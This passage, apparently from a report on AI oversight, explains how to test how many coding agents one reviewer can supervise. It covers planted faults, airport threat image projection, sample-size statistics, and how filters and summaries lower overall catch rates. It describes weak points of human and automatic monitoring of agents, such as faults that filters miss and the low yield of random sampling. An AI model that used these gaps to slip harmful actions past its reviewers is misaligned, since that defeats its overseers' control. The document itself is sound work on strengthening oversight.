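The planted faults must not cause real damage. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, used only in a test environment, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, an insulin pump system proposes an unsuitable dose and the doctor has to notice and correct it. The EDPS is more open to planting faults in live work, provided this doesn't harm anyone or worsen the operators' performance. A company can do this safely with permission prompts by changing only the text on the screen, as Anthropic did. If the fault were planted in finished code, someone would have to remove it before the code went into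 use, even if the reviewer approved it.

The planted faults should also be about as rare as real ones, because people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. This makes testing slow. If one action in 1,000 is bad and a developer reviews 200 a day, a planted fault should appear only once every five days. The company could finish ten times sooner by planting faults in 1% of actions, but the measured hit rate would probably be too high. Testing at two different fault rates would give some idea of the size of this error.

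The company then varies the number of agents and looks for the point where developers no longer meet the standard. It's better to use a different order for each developer than to add agents steadily, since people get tired and also get better with practice. Here is what ten developers might achieve, with invented numbers, if each saw ten planted faults at each level:

| Agents per developer | Planted faults caught | False-alarm rate |
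|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 of 100 | 4% |
| 2 | 88 of 100 | 4% |
| 4 | 81 of 100 | 3% |
| 6 | 64 of 100 | 1% |

The claim about six agents fails. With two agents, developers caught 88 of 100 faults, which is enough to be 95% confident that the true hit rate is above 80%, if we treat the faults as independent. With four agents, they caught 81, which isn't enough, so that result is inconclusive. With six agents, developers also stopped fewer harmless actions, which suggests that they were approving more actions of every kind.

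The average can hide large differences between developers. With two agents, eight developers might have caught all ten faults while the other two caught only four each. The claim that one person can supervise two agents would then be true for most of the group but badly wrong for those two. A company could set a limit for each developer, as US laboratories do for people who screen smears, or choose a number of agents that nearly all its trained developers can supervise.

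Each test session should last as long as a real shift, and the company should report the results hour by hour. A hit rate of 80% over a day could mean 95% in the morning and 65% in the afternoon. If so, shortening the shift might improve the hit rate more than removing an agent would.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have tested people this way for years by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags, a method called threat image projection. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) studied it in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* Under EU rules, many airports require screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum to take more training and pass a test before they return to work.

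Threat image projection also offers a way to deal with the problem of rare faults. Airports keep it running after a test, so screeners see more threats as part of their normal job. A company that kept planting faults could likewise measure its reviewers under their normal working conditions. This would also give reviewers practice and more reason to stay alert, though they would spend some time on faults that aren't real.

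The hit rate at the airport that Riz à Porta and colleagues studied was 88%. They asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 of the altered images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the planted object seemed to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Planted objects in such images should generally be easier to spot than real threats, so the 88% probably overstates the share of real threats screeners would catch.

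The scores are still useful for comparing screeners, because those who find more planted threats also do better on a separate certification test. Planted threats also looked unrealistic much less often when the software put them inside a bag (8%) than among loose items in a tray (65%). Planted commands should fit the task the agent is working on and look like the commands it normally writes. Otherwise, reviewers may learn to recognize signs that a command was planted instead of signs that it is dangerous.

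Running such a programme nationwide has been harder. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US government's watchdog, found that nearly 14% of airports sent no results from threat image projection to the national database in 2013. At some airports, the software didn't work with new X-ray machines and staff had switched it off. GAO now lists its recommendation on complete reporting as implemented.

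The US Transportation Security Administration may also replace images that almost everyone detects and review those that many people miss. This keeps the test useful for training, but a change in the hit rate may then come from the images instead of the screeners. A company that wants to compare hit rates from year to year should keep some of its planted faults at the same difficulty.

The GAO audit also shows why it matters who runs the test. In a separate programme, testers carried banned items through checkpoints to see whether screeners would find them. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports in 2015, screeners did worse than in earlier tests by local staff. Officials suspected that the local tests hadn't stayed secret, and some airports had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognise. The gap later narrowed. A company that sells a tool for supervising agents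 has an additional reason to want good results, so someone else should choose and plant the faults.

### How many faults and samples are enough?

Testing one person takes many planted faults. To show with 95% confidence that a developer catches at least 80% of faults, a company needs to plant at least 14, and the developer would have to catch all 14. Someone who catches 80% of faults on average would do this only 4% of the time. For a 90% standard, the minimum is 29. If the developer reviews 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 contains a planted fault, these tests would take 70 and 145 working days.

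Many good reviewers would also fail the minimum test. A developer whose true catch rate is 90% has only a 23% chance of catching 14 faults in a row, so the test usually wouldn't show that they meet the 80% standard. A larger test that allows a few misses is fairer but takes even longer, which is a good reason to combine results from several people or to keep planting faults and collect evidence over time.

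Comparing two workloads takes even more planted faults. If the overseer's true hit rate is 80% with two agents and 70% with four, a company would need roughly 290 planted faults at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study with 20 faults per level could easily find no significant drop even if there was one.

Companies can also look for real faults by checking a random sample of what their agents have done. Suppose reviewers check 300 actions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all actions is bad and the reviewers catch every fault, the chance of this result is:

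(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This chance is 5% when p is about 1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the actions are bad. For larger samples, dividing 3 by the number of actions gives nearly the same answer.

If the reviewers catch only a share h of the faults they see, the chance of finding nothing is higher:

(1 − hp)³⁰⁰

The limit on the fault rate becomes about 1% divided by h. The table compares perfect reviewers with reviewers who have the hit rates from the study of silent coding defects and from Anthropic's test.

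| Hit rate | Highest plausible fault rate after 300 clean checks | Clean checks needed to show it is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | About 300 |
| 39% | 2.5% | About 770 |
| 13.6% | 7.3% | About 2,200 |

With a hit rate of 13.6%, the same clean result is compatible with over seven times as many faults. An auditor with plenty of time would probably do better than testers answering prompts during a task, but the company can't assume the auditor catches every fault. It could estimate the auditor's hit rate by planting faults in the sample.

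The calculation also assumes that the 300 actions are independent. If they came from three long sessions, one misunderstanding could have affected a hundred of them, so they would provide much less evidence than 300 actions from separate sessions.

Even a limit of 1% may not be very reassuring, since it would allow up to 100 bad actions in every 10,000. And a sample in which reviewers find no bad actions doesn't measure their capacity, because the agents may have done nothing wrong.

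### Filters, samples and summaries

Few companies will ask one person to read everything a large group of agents does. Instead, a filter can pick out suspicious actions, a reviewer can check a sample, or a language model can write summaries, and each of these methods changes what a test measures.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are bad. A filter flags 89% of the bad actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones, the rates that Anthropic reported for its automatic check (though it measured them on different sets of actions). The reviewer now sees about 49 actions a day instead of 10,000, and about 18% of those are bad instead of 0.1%. If the reviewer stops 80% of the bad actions they see, the share of all bad actions that the filter and reviewer stop together is:

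0.89 × 0.80 = 71%

The reviewer looks at only 49 of the day's 10,000 actions and catches 80% of the faults among them. Only 89% of all faults get past the filter to the reviewer, so the overall catch rate is 71%, and even a perfect reviewer couldn't raise it above 89%. The company would therefore be overstating its result if it advertised that one person can oversee 10,000 actions a day and catch 80% of the faults. To measure the overall rate, testers have to plant faults before the filter and count every fault that never reaches the reviewer as a miss.

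Manheim and Homewood (2025) note in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that a factory's automated production line and its human quality control can be treated as two systems or as one. They argue that when an outside check controls what a system produces, an evaluation should cover the system and the check together. The same applies here, because the capacity to oversee 10,000 actions a day belongs to the reviewer and the filter together.

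A different filter would change that capacity. A more cautious one that flagged 98% of the bad actions and 5% of the harmless ones would leave the reviewer about 509 actions a day to check, ten times as many as before. The combined hit rate would improve only if the reviewer still caught more than 73% of the bad actions they saw at that workload.

Checking a random sample of the actions the filter allowed is a poor way to find its misses. In the original example, only about one in 9,000 of these actions is bad, so a sample of 300 has about a 3% chance of containing one. A sample with no bad actions would still be compatible with nearly 100 missed faults a day. Planting faults among the actions sent to the filter gives an answer much faster, as long as they resemble the real faults it tends to miss.

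Sampling is even less useful for stopping harm. The EDPS gives the example of auditing 10% of decision logs. For an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, that would mean checking 1,000 of them, which would take more than 33 hours at two minutes each. On average, this would find at most 10% of the faults, usually after the agent had already acted.

A summary also limits the hit rate, because a reviewer may miss a fault when the summary leaves out the important detail. Suppose summaries mention that detail for 70% of faults, and a reviewer catches 90% of those. The overall hit rate is then 63%, unless the reviewer finds some of the other faults by opening the full record. A fair test would plant faults in the agent's work, produce the summaries in the usual way and record how often the reviewer opens the full record.

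A claim about oversight capacity therefore needs to specify the filter and the kind of summary, and the company should repeat the test when either changes. The EDPS similarly recommends reviewing the oversight procedure whenever the automated system changes. But frequent testing could be expensive. Langer and colleagues point out that good tests need people trained in experimental methods, and that results from one workplace may not apply to another.

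### Three published claims

The table compares three claims about how many machines or agents one person can supervise with the test described above.

| | Coding agents | Robot swarm | Self-driving vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number per person | About 4 | About 100 | 5–7 |
| Basis for the number | What developers said they would be comfortable with | Completed missions and estimated workload | How well people monitored the vehicles |
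| Planted faults | No | No | Yes, but vehicles usually reported them |
| Did researchers compare several fixed numbers? | No | No | Yes: 3, 5, 7 and 9 |
| People tested | 16 | 2 | 24 |
| Length of session | 20 minutes | Shifts in a field exercise | 15 minutes |

Long and colleagues' figure for coding agents, which comes from their test of a tool for managing several agents, is only a preference and isn't based on a count of missed faults. In a follow-up, researchers could plant silent defects in the agents' code, require the developers to review it, and compare how many defects they catch with two, four and six agents. This would also show whether people who worked faster with the tool caught as many faults.

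Adams and colleagues' claim about 100 robots doesn't include the share of failing robots that the commander noticed. Researchers could measure this by making some robots search the wrong building while reporting normal progress, then recording how many the commander found and how long it took. They would also need commanders who hadn't helped to build the system. Even then, the result would describe the combined performance of the commander, the spotters and the software, not one person's capacity.

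Bogg and Birrell's study of self-driving vehicles comes closest to a proper test. They planted events, compared several fixed numbers of vehicles and recorded unnecessary calls for help as well as missed ones. People monitored best with five to seven vehicles, but because the study didn't set an acceptable miss rate in advance, it doesn't establish the largest number they could oversee to a stated standard. The events were also frequent, and fairly easy to notice because the vehicle always stopped.

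A stronger version of the study would use full shifts and much rarer events, and include some problems that the vehicles didn't report. If people overseeing seven vehicles still caught the required share of problems, a company could use that number for the same vehicles and screens and similarly trained staff.
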